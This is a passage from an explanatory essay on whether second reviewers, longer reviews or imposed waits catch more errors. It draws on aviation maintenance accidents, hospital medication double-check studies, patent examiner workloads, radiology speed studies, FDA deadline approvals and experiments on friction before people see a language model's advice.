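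The reason for leaving it off was that if a few bolts failed, the rest would still hold the windscreen. The designers used 90 bolts mainly to keep air from leaking past the seal, and far fewer could have held the windscreen against the cabin pressure. But that reasoning assumes that the bolts fail separately, and they can all be wrong for the same reason if one man chooses them all from the wrong drawer.

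The current American definition of a required inspection item looks better suited to this case because it is based on what would happen if someone used the wrong parts. American rules are also meant to keep one person from repeating an error on twin-engine aircraft that fly far from any airport. An airline should avoid working on the same critical system for both engines during one maintenance visit. If it can't, it must use different technicians or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work, and someone must test the result on the ground. Otherwise, a technician who misunderstood how to fit a part could disable both engines.

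According to a passage that appears to come from the accident report's findings, posted on the pilots' forum PPRuNe under the heading *Inter check actioned*, an independent final inspection would have had a "high probability" of detecting the error. The physical evidence supports this. The heads of the thinner bolts had 27 percent less area than those of the correct ones, and British Airways later checked the rest of its fleet by looking at the bolt heads. But those inspectors knew what to look for, and an ordinary inspector that morning would not have. The shift manager had spent about two hours on the job without noticing the difference.

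Nothing else was likely to catch the mistake on the ground. Neither the regulator nor the manufacturer required a cabin pressure test after the work, so the windscreen was first tested with passengers on board. British Airways had audits and regular sample checks of finished work, but the AAIB found that these didn't directly monitor how shift managers worked. An auditor who spent two days at Birmingham in 1988 reported a high standard.

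### Flight 1282 and the missing record

The American rules can also fail if nobody records a job that should trigger an inspection. On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a panel came off the side of the Boeing 737-9 at about 14,830 feet. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew returned safely to Portland.

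The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory. Workers there had to open the plug so that others could redo some rivets beside it, and opening it meant removing the four bolts that stopped it from sliding upwards. Someone later closed the plug without putting the bolts back. Investigators never found the bolts or learned who closed the plug, as Michigan Public (2025) reported from the NTSB's final meeting. Even one bolt could have prevented the blowout.

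Boeing's own procedure should have caught this. Boeing had already accepted the plug as correctly installed, so anyone who disturbed it had to create a removal record listing the parts removed and the work and quality assurance sign-offs needed to restore the installation. Nobody created one, so no inspector was due to look at the closed plug, and none did. The required inspection was triggered only if the people whose work it was meant to check created the record.

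Workers rarely opened a plug, and nobody with experience of the job was on duty when this one was opened or closed. The NTSB found that the instructions for removing parts were neither clear nor easy to use, and that workers hadn't been trained well enough to create removal records. Compliance problems went back at least ten years and persisted despite corrections that Boeing made and the FAA accepted. The NTSB named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause, and the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor.

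After delivery, the remaining checks had little chance of finding the fault. The plug moved up by fractions of an inch over a series of flights, which a routine preflight inspection couldn't have detected. A captain and dispatcher could follow every rule about weather, fuel and alternates, believe the flight was safe, and sign. Their agreement added no protection against this fault because neither had any evidence of it.

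### What a longer review would have changed

Extra time might have helped a little before flight 5390, since the shift manager skipped the parts catalogue partly because he thought it would take too long. But he was also confident that the old bolts were correct, and the AAIB regarded his poor practices that night as symptoms of a longer-term failure to follow procedures. A second person spending a few minutes comparing a bolt with the catalogue would probably have helped more than another two hours of his own attention. That person would also have needed the authority to keep the aircraft in the hangar, because the stores supervisor raised the right objection and the job went ahead anyway.

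Nobody inspected the plug at the Boeing factory, so a rule requiring longer inspections would have made no difference. Making every finished aircraft wait another 24 hours wouldn't have helped either, because the bolts would still have been missing. The factory needed a way to notice that someone had opened the plug, even if nobody filled in the form, and then an inspector who could refuse to pass it until the bolts were in.

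## When must a second clinician sign before treatment goes ahead?

Hospitals often ask a second professional to sign for a decision, but treatment only sometimes has to wait for this countersignature. A pharmacist who won't approve a drug order can keep the drug from leaving the pharmacy, whereas a senior doctor who signs a trainee's note in the morning can't stop treatment the trainee began at midnight. The two signatures can look the same in the patient's record, but we can tell them apart by asking what would have happened to the patient if the second person had refused to sign.

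### Signatures that hold the treatment

When a doctor in an American hospital orders a drug, a pharmacist usually reviews the order before the patient's first dose. The pharmacist checks for problems such as an allergy, a wrong dose or an interaction with another drug, and contacts the doctor about any concerns. The pharmacy holds the drug until they resolve them.

The federal rule behind this practice is broader than the practice. According to the inspection manual of CMS, the agency that oversees Medicare and Medicaid, hospitals must meet federal conditions of participation to be paid by these public insurance programmes. One condition, which also appears in CMS guidance on pharmacy services, is that a pharmacist must supervise all compounding, packaging and dispensing of drugs. A pharmacist could do this without reading every order, but inspectors ask whether the pharmacy routinely reviews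 orders before the first dose and what evidence the hospital can show.

Many hospitals are also accredited by the Joint Commission, a private body that renumbered its standards in January 2026. According to its webinar on the changes, *Accreditation 360* (2025), the supervision of dispensing is now in standard MM.15.01.01, and review while the pharmacy is closed is in NPG.14.01.01. The requirements themselves did not change.

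Standard NPG.14.01.01 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) covers hospitals whose own pharmacy isn't always open. While the pharmacy is open, a pharmacist reviews each order before the patient gets the drug. While it is closed, another health professional whom the hospital considers qualified reviews each order instead. A pharmacist must go back over all of these orders as soon as one is available, but the patient may already have taken the drug by then. Staff can also override an automatic dispensing cabinet to get a drug out. The hospital must decide which overrides to review and how often, but it doesn't have to review them all.

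A bad order can get through even when the drug is held until someone reviews it. In the Joint Commission's recent hospital inspections, failure to clarify a doubtful order was the second most common problem with medicines, with 223 findings. Wolters Kluwer (2026), a company that sells compliance services, describes hospitals that had policies for pharmacist review but still had active orders with unresolved duplications, such as two or more as-needed drugs for the same pain. The nurse then has to guess which drug the doctor meant.

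Some holds happen at the patient's side. Just before an operation, the surgical team must take a "time-out" and agree on the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. Like the agreement between a captain and a dispatcher, the time-out has no minimum length. If one person prepares a drug during the operation and another will give it, two qualified people must first check the label both visually and aloud.

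Before a blood transfusion, two staff members commonly compare the label on the bag with the patient's wristband, because the wrong blood group can kill. The Joint Commission's patient identification goal requires at least two identifiers, such as a name and a record number, and doesn't allow the room number as one. It doesn't require two people to check them. *Double Check on Double Checks* (Patient Safety Solutions newsletter, 2019) warns that transfusion reactions have occurred after two people had supposedly verified the blood.

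In England, each hospital decides much of this for itself. *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals* asked which drugs needed a double-check before a nurse could give them. Of the 97 hospitals with usable answers, 97 percent required one for injected or infused chemotherapy, 85 percent for intravenous drugs and 83 percent for children's doses. The survey left out controlled drugs such as strong opioids because it treated double-checking them as a legal requirement. Those checks are partly meant to prevent theft, which mainly requires the second nurse to watch, so they might work well for that purpose even if they rarely catch a wrong dose.

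### Signatures that come afterwards

Suppose a nurse phones the on-call doctor at two in the morning about a patient in pain. The doctor orders a drug, and the nurse writes down the order and gives the first dose. Later the doctor authenticates the order, which means signing to confirm it. If the nurse misheard the dose, the signature comes too late to prevent the first wrong dose, but the doctor may notice the mistake before the second dose. The signature also confirms who gave the order.

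A senior doctor who countersigns a trainee's note takes responsibility for the plan and can change it, and the trainee may learn from the corrections. Overnight scans often get two readings for a similar reason. A trainee or remote radiologist gives a preliminary reading so that the emergency doctor can act, and a senior specialist gives the final reading in the morning. If the specialist sees a small bleed that the first reader missed, the hospital has to find the patient, who may have gone home.

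With this kind of review, a slow reviewer leaves any mistake in place for longer but doesn't delay the treatment. The legal deadline for paperwork does little to prevent late corrections, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives hospitals up to 30 days after discharge to complete a patient's medical record. A correction on day 29 would make the record accurate but might not help the patient.

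The Joint Commission's rule on critical test results requires each hospital to decide which results are critical, who reports them to whom, and how long the report may take once the result is available. The hospital must also check how promptly its staff report these results.

Because nothing waits for a later signature, hardly anyone may notice if the senior doctor rubber-stamps the note and becomes a liability sponge.

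### The arithmetic of two reviewers

A second reviewer adds protection by catching errors that the first one missed. For any pair of reviewers:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error, together they miss 4 percent (0.20 × 0.20). If the second misses exactly the same errors as the first, together they miss 20 percent, which is no better than one reviewer alone.

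Real pairs usually fall in between, even if the two people never speak, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and everyone catches them, while each reviewer misses 40 percent of the other half. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent of all errors. Together they miss 0.40 × 0.40 = 16 percent of the hard ones, which is 8 percent of all errors and twice the 4 percent we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

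Two reviewers can also rely on the same faulty source, as a captain and dispatcher do when a storm warning is missing from the file. If a child's chart gives the wrong weight, having two nurses calculate the dose separately wouldn't catch the error, but weighing the child again would.

### A checker who already knows the answer

Suppose a nurse needs to draw up 0.5 ml of a drug for a child but misplaces the decimal point and draws up 5 ml. She shows a colleague the syringe and asks him to confirm that it contains 5 ml. He can look carefully, truthfully say yes, and still miss the error. To check independently, he would have to read the order, work out the volume from the child's weight and the strength of the drug, and only then look at the syringe.

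Researchers call a check "primed" if the first nurse tells the second nurse something that could influence the result. Pharmacy Times (2003) advises against sharing the answer beforehand because other people's opinions can sway a checker, especially if those people have more authority or experience. A newly qualified nurse who gets 0.5 ml after a senior colleague has said 5 ml may assume her own calculation is wrong.

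Priming raises the share of the first nurse's missed errors that the second nurse also misses. If that share rises to three-quarters (an invented figure), the pair misses 0.20 × 0.75 = 15 percent of errors. The second nurse then cuts misses by 5 percentage points, while an independent check could cut them by 16.

### What researchers have found on the wards

Double-checking is common, but there is little good evidence behind it. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) searched five databases and found 13 studies, ten of them observational. They rated only three as good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking changed how much harm patients suffered. Koyama and colleagues concluded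 that the evidence was insufficient, which doesn't mean that double-checks don't work.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison in which there were 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks. If the second check accounted for the whole difference, it prevented about one error in every 1,160 medications. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small effect mattered clinically.

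The health researcher Johanna Westbrook and colleagues published a much more detailed study in 2021. Westbrook draws on it in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) to argue against mandatory double-checks. For the study, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

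The hospital's policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did one for 36 (1 percent), a primed check for 92.5 percent, and an incomplete check or none for the rest. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without. Those rates are high partly because the researchers counted as an error any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing.

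This is good evidence that a written policy of independent checking didn't produce independent checks. It is weaker evidence about what primed checks achieve, because the comparison group had only 231 doses. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and wards, their results were compatible with the odds of an error being anywhere from about a third lower to about a fifth higher with primed checks. They couldn't assess the effect of independent checks because there were only 36.

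Double-checks were optional under the policy for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of them. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with the optional check and 37 without. The nurses who asked for a check tended to be less experienced, so they may have asked when they felt unsure. The checks weren't assigned at random, so other differences between the doses could also explain the gap.

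Simulations show that two people can go through a check and still miss an error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses discussed the step that contained the error but didn't notice it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, participants carried out a median of one of the seven items in the double-check.

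### The trial of independent checks

Until 2026, nobody had tested whether a truly independent double-check finds more errors than a check by one nurse. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In each two-hour session, a pair of nurses gave drugs with single checks and with independent double-checks, in random order. The researchers created 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses.

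The table below gives the share of errors that nurses detected. The last column, which isn't from the trial, gives the share a pair would detect if each nurse performed as well as a nurse working alone and their misses were independent.

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
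| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to what the arithmetic predicts. With a second check, early-career nurses found far less than 93 percent of the errors. They found slightly fewer than they did without one, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

One likely reason is that people try less hard when they know someone else will also check, which psychologists call social loafing. Early-career nurses detected 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Keeping two reviewers apart doesn't prevent this. If knowing about the second check makes each reviewer miss 45 percent of errors instead of 20 percent, the pair will miss about 20 percent (0.45 × 0.45) even if their misses are independent, which is no better than one reviewer checking alone.

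Westbrook's 2026 article reports that nurses in this trial were 10 percent less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to describe each nurse's own performance, because the pairs found more errors than single nurses did. But the article is right that independent checks have a practical problem. They took about five minutes longer per set of medications, and nurses overwhelmingly told the researchers they couldn't do them on a busy ward. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or weaken the checks, lists interruptions, crowded work areas and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers.

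*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), an earlier simulation study, also found some benefit. Nurses who double-checked in pairs identified more errors, but still missed many. Both trials used simulations with planted errors, which probably made the nurses more alert than they would be at the end of a long shift.

### The case for checking fewer drugs

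People who still defend double-checks mostly accept that hospitals use them too often. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, argues in ECRI's *Independent Double Checks* that they are worth the effort if hospitals use them "judiciously and properly". It recommends them for selected high-alert drugs, those most likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake. Pharmacy Times gave similar advice in 2003, naming chemotherapy, insulin, opiates and drugs that prevent blood clots.

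Defenders of independent double checks say they recommend a different practice from the one Koyama and colleagues mostly reviewed. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* points out that more than half of the studies in the review looked at checks on all types of medication, and very few looked only at selected high-alert drugs. None compared the error rates of independent and primed checks. A nurse who must get a second signature thirty times a shift has good reason to hurry, but one who needs it twice might have time to let a colleague work out the dose alone.

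This seems a reasonable argument for trying fewer and better checks, and the 2026 trial supports part of it, since independent checks did help experienced nurses. Catching an extra error also matters more with insulin than with a vitamin. But the trial doesn't support the view that independence alone makes a check work, and none of the studies in the 2020 review showed that double-checks reduce harm, even from dangerous drugs.

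Defenders also distinguish between kinds of error. Patient Safety Solutions reports that ISMP thinks a bar-code scan may be better than a second nurse at confirming the patient, drug and dose, while a second person may be better at catching a wrongly programmed infusion pump or a drug connected to the wrong line. According to Patient Safety Solutions (2024), ISMP and its Canadian counterpart still list independent double-checks as a possible safeguard for high-alert drugs, but want hospitals to limit their use of these checks.

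Some hospitals have tried working without double-checks. In a 2024 study described by Westbrook, Leah Konwinski and colleagues examined an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring them for high-risk drugs. Errors, deaths and lengths of stay didn't increase over 40 months and 4,417 children. That is encouraging, because defenders of double-checking most want a second nurse for these drugs. But a study of one unit could fail to detect a small rise in a rare and fatal kind of error.

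In a larger test, described in *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to remove routine double-checks from six services in three English NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals. The software will no longer require a second signature, and a single check will become the default. Newly qualified and temporary staff can ask a colleague about a specific point, such as a hard calculation, without repeating the whole check together. This first study is meant to test whether the change is workable, before a randomised trial measures its effects. It excludes cancer wards, so it won't show whether nurses can safely drop the second check for chemotherapy, the treatment for which English hospitals most often required one.

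## Do reviewers catch more errors when they have more time?

An organisation could give its reviewer more time instead of adding a second one. The benefit is hard to measure because difficult cases take longer and also produce more mistakes. If researchers compared long reviews with short ones, the long ones could look worse even if every extra minute helped. They need review time to change for a reason unrelated to how hard the case is. This happens at the US Patent Office, which gives its examiners fewer hours per application each time it promotes them.

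### Patent examiners who lose hours on promotion

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and non-obvious enough to deserve a patent. Applicants may wait several years for a final decision, but examiners spend only 19 hours on each application on average, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). In that time the examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), compares them with the invention, writes up any objections and deals with the applicant's replies.

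The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant it unless they can set out a reason to refuse. Examiners must justify a refusal in writing, but they need essentially no written justification to grant a patent. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected examiners who were short of time to err towards granting patents that the office should have refused.

They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.16 million applications that reached a decision by mid-2012. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, so a newly promoted examiner shouldn't get better inventions. The researchers checked this by looking at whether applicants had already filed in Europe or Japan, which examiners can't influence, and found no meaningful change with promotion.

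The table shows the hours allowed for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the change in the same examiners' grant rates across all fields. The last column comes from a version of the analysis that estimates the effect of years of experience separately.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Rise with experience estimated separately |
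|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The office granted 68 percent of applications overall, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. It doesn't prove that the extra patents were mistakes, since examiners with more time might have been too strict. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,103 American patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices granted 44 percent of these. The figure was 7 points lower for patents approved by GS-14 examiners than for those approved by GS-7 examiners. The foreign decisions suggest, but don't prove,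 that the extra patents were weaker than average.

As examiners lost hours, obviousness made up a smaller share of their objections. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, which takes longer than finding a single document that already describes the invention. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the prior art listed in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they were searching less.

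The main weakness is that promotion changes more than the hours. The last two steps in the table also let examiners sign decisions without a senior colleague's review, and less supervised examiners might grant more patents for that reason alone. Grant rates also rose after the earlier promotions, which didn't formally change supervision. However, Frakes and Wasserman accept that supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight after those promotions.

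Changes in grant rates between promotions make that explanation less likely. An examiner's grant rate jumped after a promotion and then gradually fell. By the ninth year at GS-14, it was more than 5 percentage points below its level on arrival, although the allotted hours hadn't changed. Supervision could explain this only if supervisors suddenly relaxed their scrutiny and then slowly tightened it again. Frakes and Wasserman think it more plausible that examiners learned to find good objections in the time they had. If so, experience can partly compensate for having less time, though the few examiners who stay at one grade for many years may not be typical.

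IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports the professors' estimate that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points. That matches the higher of their two estimates, and the lower one is about half as large. Doubling a GS-14 examiner's time would raise it from 23.4 hours to 46.8, close to what GS-7 examiners already get, but a GS-7 examiner would get about 90 hours, which is far outside the range in the data.

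### Radiologists who read faster

A more direct test is to ask reviewers to hurry. In one pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed, and another 12 of similar complexity at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 readings at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

Because the experimenters set the pace, the difficulty of the scans can't easily explain the difference. But the result rests on five people and ten extra scans. It also measures the effect of suddenly having to work twice as fast, whereas a promoted patent examiner loses a tenth of the time and has years to adjust.

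Hurrying may also reduce false alarms. In another experiment, 14 radiologists read 90 images in three batches at different speeds, and their false positives fell under time pressure. Nearly all of them could report in half their usual time, but they said they couldn't keep up that pace. A hurried reviewer may simply object less often, whether or not there is a fault. A manager who judged a sign-off by how often it delayed good cases might think faster review had improved it.

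Muroff and Berlin warn against relying heavily on research like this. They found that many papers on the subject are based on a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans, according to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* They consider that acceptable for a pilot study but a poor basis for conclusions about radiologists in general.

Records of ordinary work give less clear results than the experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a retrospective comparison of reports with and without discrepancies. CT reports with a discrepancy took an average of 25.8 minutes, compared with 25.0 minutes for the others. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Neither difference was statistically significant.

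This is weak evidence that speed doesn't matter. The comparison covered only 27 CT exams and 30 X-ray exams, and CT reporting times typically varied by about 16 minutes either way, so an average difference of several minutes could easily have gone undetected. Difficulty may also have hidden an effect of speed. If radiologists spend longer on confusing scans and still get more of them wrong, that can offset any benefit of extra time in the averages.

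Other researchers have counted scans per shift instead of minutes per scan. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists who read brain, head, neck and spine scans averaged 46.6 exams on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one.

The gap looks like good evidence that busy radiologists are less accurate, but part of it would appear even if they weren't. A shift with 60 exams offers twice as many chances for an error as a shift with 30. If every exam has the same small chance of going wrong, then:

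average exams on shifts with an error ≈ average exams per shift + (standard deviation)² / average exams per shift

The average is about 34 exams, so a standard deviation of 21 would add about 13, which is the whole gap. Shifts might well vary that much if the data mix quiet nights with busy days.

The study also found that radiologists who failed to see something had read an average of 49.5 exams on that shift, while those who saw it but misinterpreted it had read 43.3. Extra opportunities for error alone should raise both averages equally, so the difference suggests that people overlook more when they are busy. However, emergency shifts could be both busier and more prone to missed findings.

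### Pharmacists with more orders per shift

Pharmacists who review hospital drug orders face a similar trade-off between volume and attention. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* covers order checking by 50 pharmacists at one hospital from July 2011 to June 2012. They verified 1,887,751 orders, and the hospital's voluntary reporting system recorded 92 errors.

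Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely*, reporting on the same data, gives 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when each pharmacist verified 100 to 200 orders, 8.44 for 201 to 400 orders, and 11.11 above 400. These rates are per shift, so they would rise with the number of orders even if pharmacists checked every order equally well.

Comparing the middle of each range roughly corrects for the number of orders. Going from 150 to 300 orders doubles the opportunities for error, but errors more than tripled, so workload may have a real effect. Going from 300 to, say, 450 orders adds 50% more opportunities, while errors rose by only about a third, so the top range shows no sign of a further drop in accuracy. This correction assumes similar staffing across the three ranges, but the number of pharmacists on a shift was itself associated with the error rate.

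The count also includes only errors that somebody noticed and chose to report, which was one for every 20,500 orders. The observers who followed nurses in Sydney found about 70 errors per 100 doses, though they were watching a different task and used a much broader definition. Voluntary reports probably still miss a great deal, and a pharmacist with 400 orders to check may have less time to file them.

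The hospital's researchers wanted further studies to identify the highest number of orders per hour that pharmacists could verify safely, according to Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015). They didn't claim to have found that limit themselves. A manager who capped shifts at 400 orders because of this study would be treating the boundary of a statistical category as a tested limit.

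Even when researchers measure how long a review takes, they can't always tell whether the extra time helped the reviewer catch more errors. *Effect of Pharmacy Student Peer Supervision on the Accuracy of Admission Medication Reconciliation* covers 317 lists of the drugs that patients were taking when they entered hospital. Students prepared the lists and a pharmacist corrected them. Pharmacists who spent longer on a list corrected more errors, with a correlation of 0.45. But correcting errors takes time, so some reviews may have been longer because the lists had more errors to correct.

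The same study also compared two ways of preparing the lists, which is more informative. When another student supervised the work first, the pharmacist spent an average of 11 minutes instead of 23 and corrected an average of 0.9 errors instead of 1.5. Pharmacists probably found fewer errors because fewer remained. Shorter reviews can therefore mean that the work was better when it arrived, but a careless reviewer would also spend less time and correct fewer errors.

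### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The best-known argument about hurried reviewers concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves new medicines in the United States. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of the review, and the agency aims to decide by a set date. A March 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, linked approvals shortly before this date to more safety problems later.

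The FDA objected almost immediately. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency couldn't reproduce the numbers and planned to send the journal a detailed letter. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the differences between the two sets of data weren't small. He added that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If that is right, the drugs approved at other times are a minority that may differ from the rest in many ways.

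Carpenter then corrected the study. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, he acknowledged mistakes the FDA had pointed out, but said that the agency's own records also contained errors and that his conclusions still held. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005 had a 15 percent chance of being flagged for a severe safety problem.

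Fifteen percent of 88 drugs is about 13. If four of those were in the wrong category, the rate would fall to about 10 percent. Errors in a few approval dates or safety records can therefore change the rate a good deal, which helps explain why both sides argued so much about the data.

Carpenter published a longer analysis with other colleagues in 2012, but the dispute continued. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the analysis still contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, factors that could affect both when the FDA approves a drug and how safe the drug turns out to be. They ran their own analysis with cleaned data and added some of these variables.

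In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, mostly later than those in the earlier study. They also found more safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline. But they found fewer problems among drugs that the agency had reviewed in under 200 days than among those with longer reviews.

These two findings are compatible, because a drug approved just before its deadline has usually had a long review. Suppose the FDA has 300 days to review each of two drugs, and it approves the first on day 150 and the second on day 299. Only the second counts as a near-deadline approval, but its review lasted almost twice as long. If the second drug later turns out to be less safe, the reason can't simply be that its review was shorter.

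The second drug may have been a harder case from the start, while the first had clear evidence and raised few questions, so reviewers finished early. If so, moving the deadline would do nothing for safety. Alternatively, the reviewers may still have had open questions on day 290 and dropped some of them to finish on time. A later deadline might then help, but it might also just delay the rush. It would be more useful to let reviewers stop the clock when an important question is still open, much as a dispatcher can delay a flight.

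Two research teams have found a correlation between near-deadline approvals and later safety problems, and that finding still stands. Nobody has established how much of it is due to the deadline and how much to the drugs themselves. Neither team showed that longer reviews make drugs safer. If anything, Downing's finding links short reviews to fewer safety problems, probably because easy cases finish early.

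### Slowing people down before they take an AI's advice

A patent examiner short of time still has to read the application, but someone reviewing an AI system's answer can accept it without checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Designers have tried to counter this bias by making the answer slower or harder to get.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) concluded that designs they called "cognitive forcing functions" could reduce over-reliance on AI. La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, list three of them. The user may have to wait a certain number of seconds for the AI's answer, ask for it explicitly, or receive it only as a second opinion. Only the first imposes a wait. In the third, the person forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, which resembles an independent check, so success with that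 design wouldn't show that a timer works.

In their 2025 paper, La Rosa and Beretta make an argument about design and report no experiment of their own. They warn that badly designed or excessive friction can frustrate people, and that people can get used to it. Someone who meets the same ten-second delay fifty times a day may learn to look at another screen until it ends. La Rosa and Beretta also think that adding friction may be ineffective or even harmful when a decision is urgent.

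In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested extra effort instead of a timed delay. They asked 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on American foreign policy, elementary mathematics, computer science and biology. Participants could press a button to see a language model's recommended answer, which was sometimes wrong.

Before the main test, everyone took a short quiz on each topic. In one group, when people asked for the model's prediction on a topic where they had done better than the model, they first saw a message with the number of questions out of ten that they and the model would typically get right. It also asked whether they really wanted to see the prediction, and they had to click again to see it. The other group saw the prediction after one click.

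The obstacle made people look at the advice less often, but their accuracy didn't change significantly. Collins and colleagues regard this as encouraging, because people did more of the thinking themselves without doing worse. The result is less encouraging for someone designing a sign-off to catch more errors, since these participants didn't clearly do so.

The extra click also came with a reminder that the model was worse than the person at mathematics. That alone is a good reason to ignore the model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of the added effort.

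People in the obstacle group also asked for less advice in biology, where nobody met the obstacle because nobody had done well enough on the quiz. They may have concluded that the model was poor in general, although it did no worse than they did in biology. If an organisation added a warning to one kind of AI recommendation, its staff could start ignoring good recommendations of another kind.

The experiment had other limits. Five quiz questions per topic give only a rough idea of someone's ability. The researchers recorded only final answers, so they couldn't tell whether the advice had changed anyone's mind or just confirmed what the person already thought. The participants answered exam questions without the queue or production target that a professional reviewer has. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, which could make people less watchful and leave fewer errors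 for them to catch during a delay.

### Where extra minutes stop helping

Extra time should help most when the reviewer doesn't have enough time to finish the basic task. Suppose a file contains 16 faults, and a reviewer finds half of the remaining faults in every ten minutes of study (both figures are invented). The reviewer finds eight faults in the first ten minutes, four in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth, so each further fault takes longer to find.

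The patent data fit this pattern loosely. Between GS-7 and GS-12, examiners of AI applications lose 13.5 hours, and the grant rate rises by 4.9 points when experience is estimated separately. Between GS-12 and GS-14, they lose another 8.2 hours, and the grant rate rises by a further 5.4 points. The increase per hour lost is about 0.4 points over the first range and about 0.7 over the second. This only hints that the last cuts do the most damage, because the hours are for AI applications while the grant rates cover all fields, and the later promotions also reduce supervision.

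In the patent data, more time may still help even at 45 hours, since examiners granted more patents after the first cut in their time. The radiologists missed much more when they read faster than normal, which gives managers a good reason not to double the pace. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would have missed less at half speed, so it doesn't justify doubling the time allowed.

The point at which the gains flatten must also depend on the case. A pharmacist may need seconds to confirm a routine painkiller and ten minutes to check a prescription for a patient with kidney failure who takes twelve other drugs. A rule that allowed two minutes for each would waste time on the first and leave too little for the second. More time also won't help a reviewer find faults that nothing in the file reveals, like the missing bolts on flight 1282.

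All the evidence that more time helps is about time someone spends working on the case. It gives little support to an imposed wait that leaves the examination unchanged. Such a wait may give an affected person time to object, as the first section explained, but there is no good reason to expect it to make the reviewer more accurate. For example, patent applicants already wait for years. If the patent office held every application for another six months but kept the same quotas, the examiner would still have about 19 hours to look for a reason to refuse each one.

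## What does waiting cost, and when may action come before review?

A wait can harm the people waiting even when it doesn't help the reviewer. A hold delays every case, including those with nothing wrong, but protects people only when the review changes something. To judge a hold, we need to know how often that happens and how the delay affects everyone else.

### Waiting for the insurer

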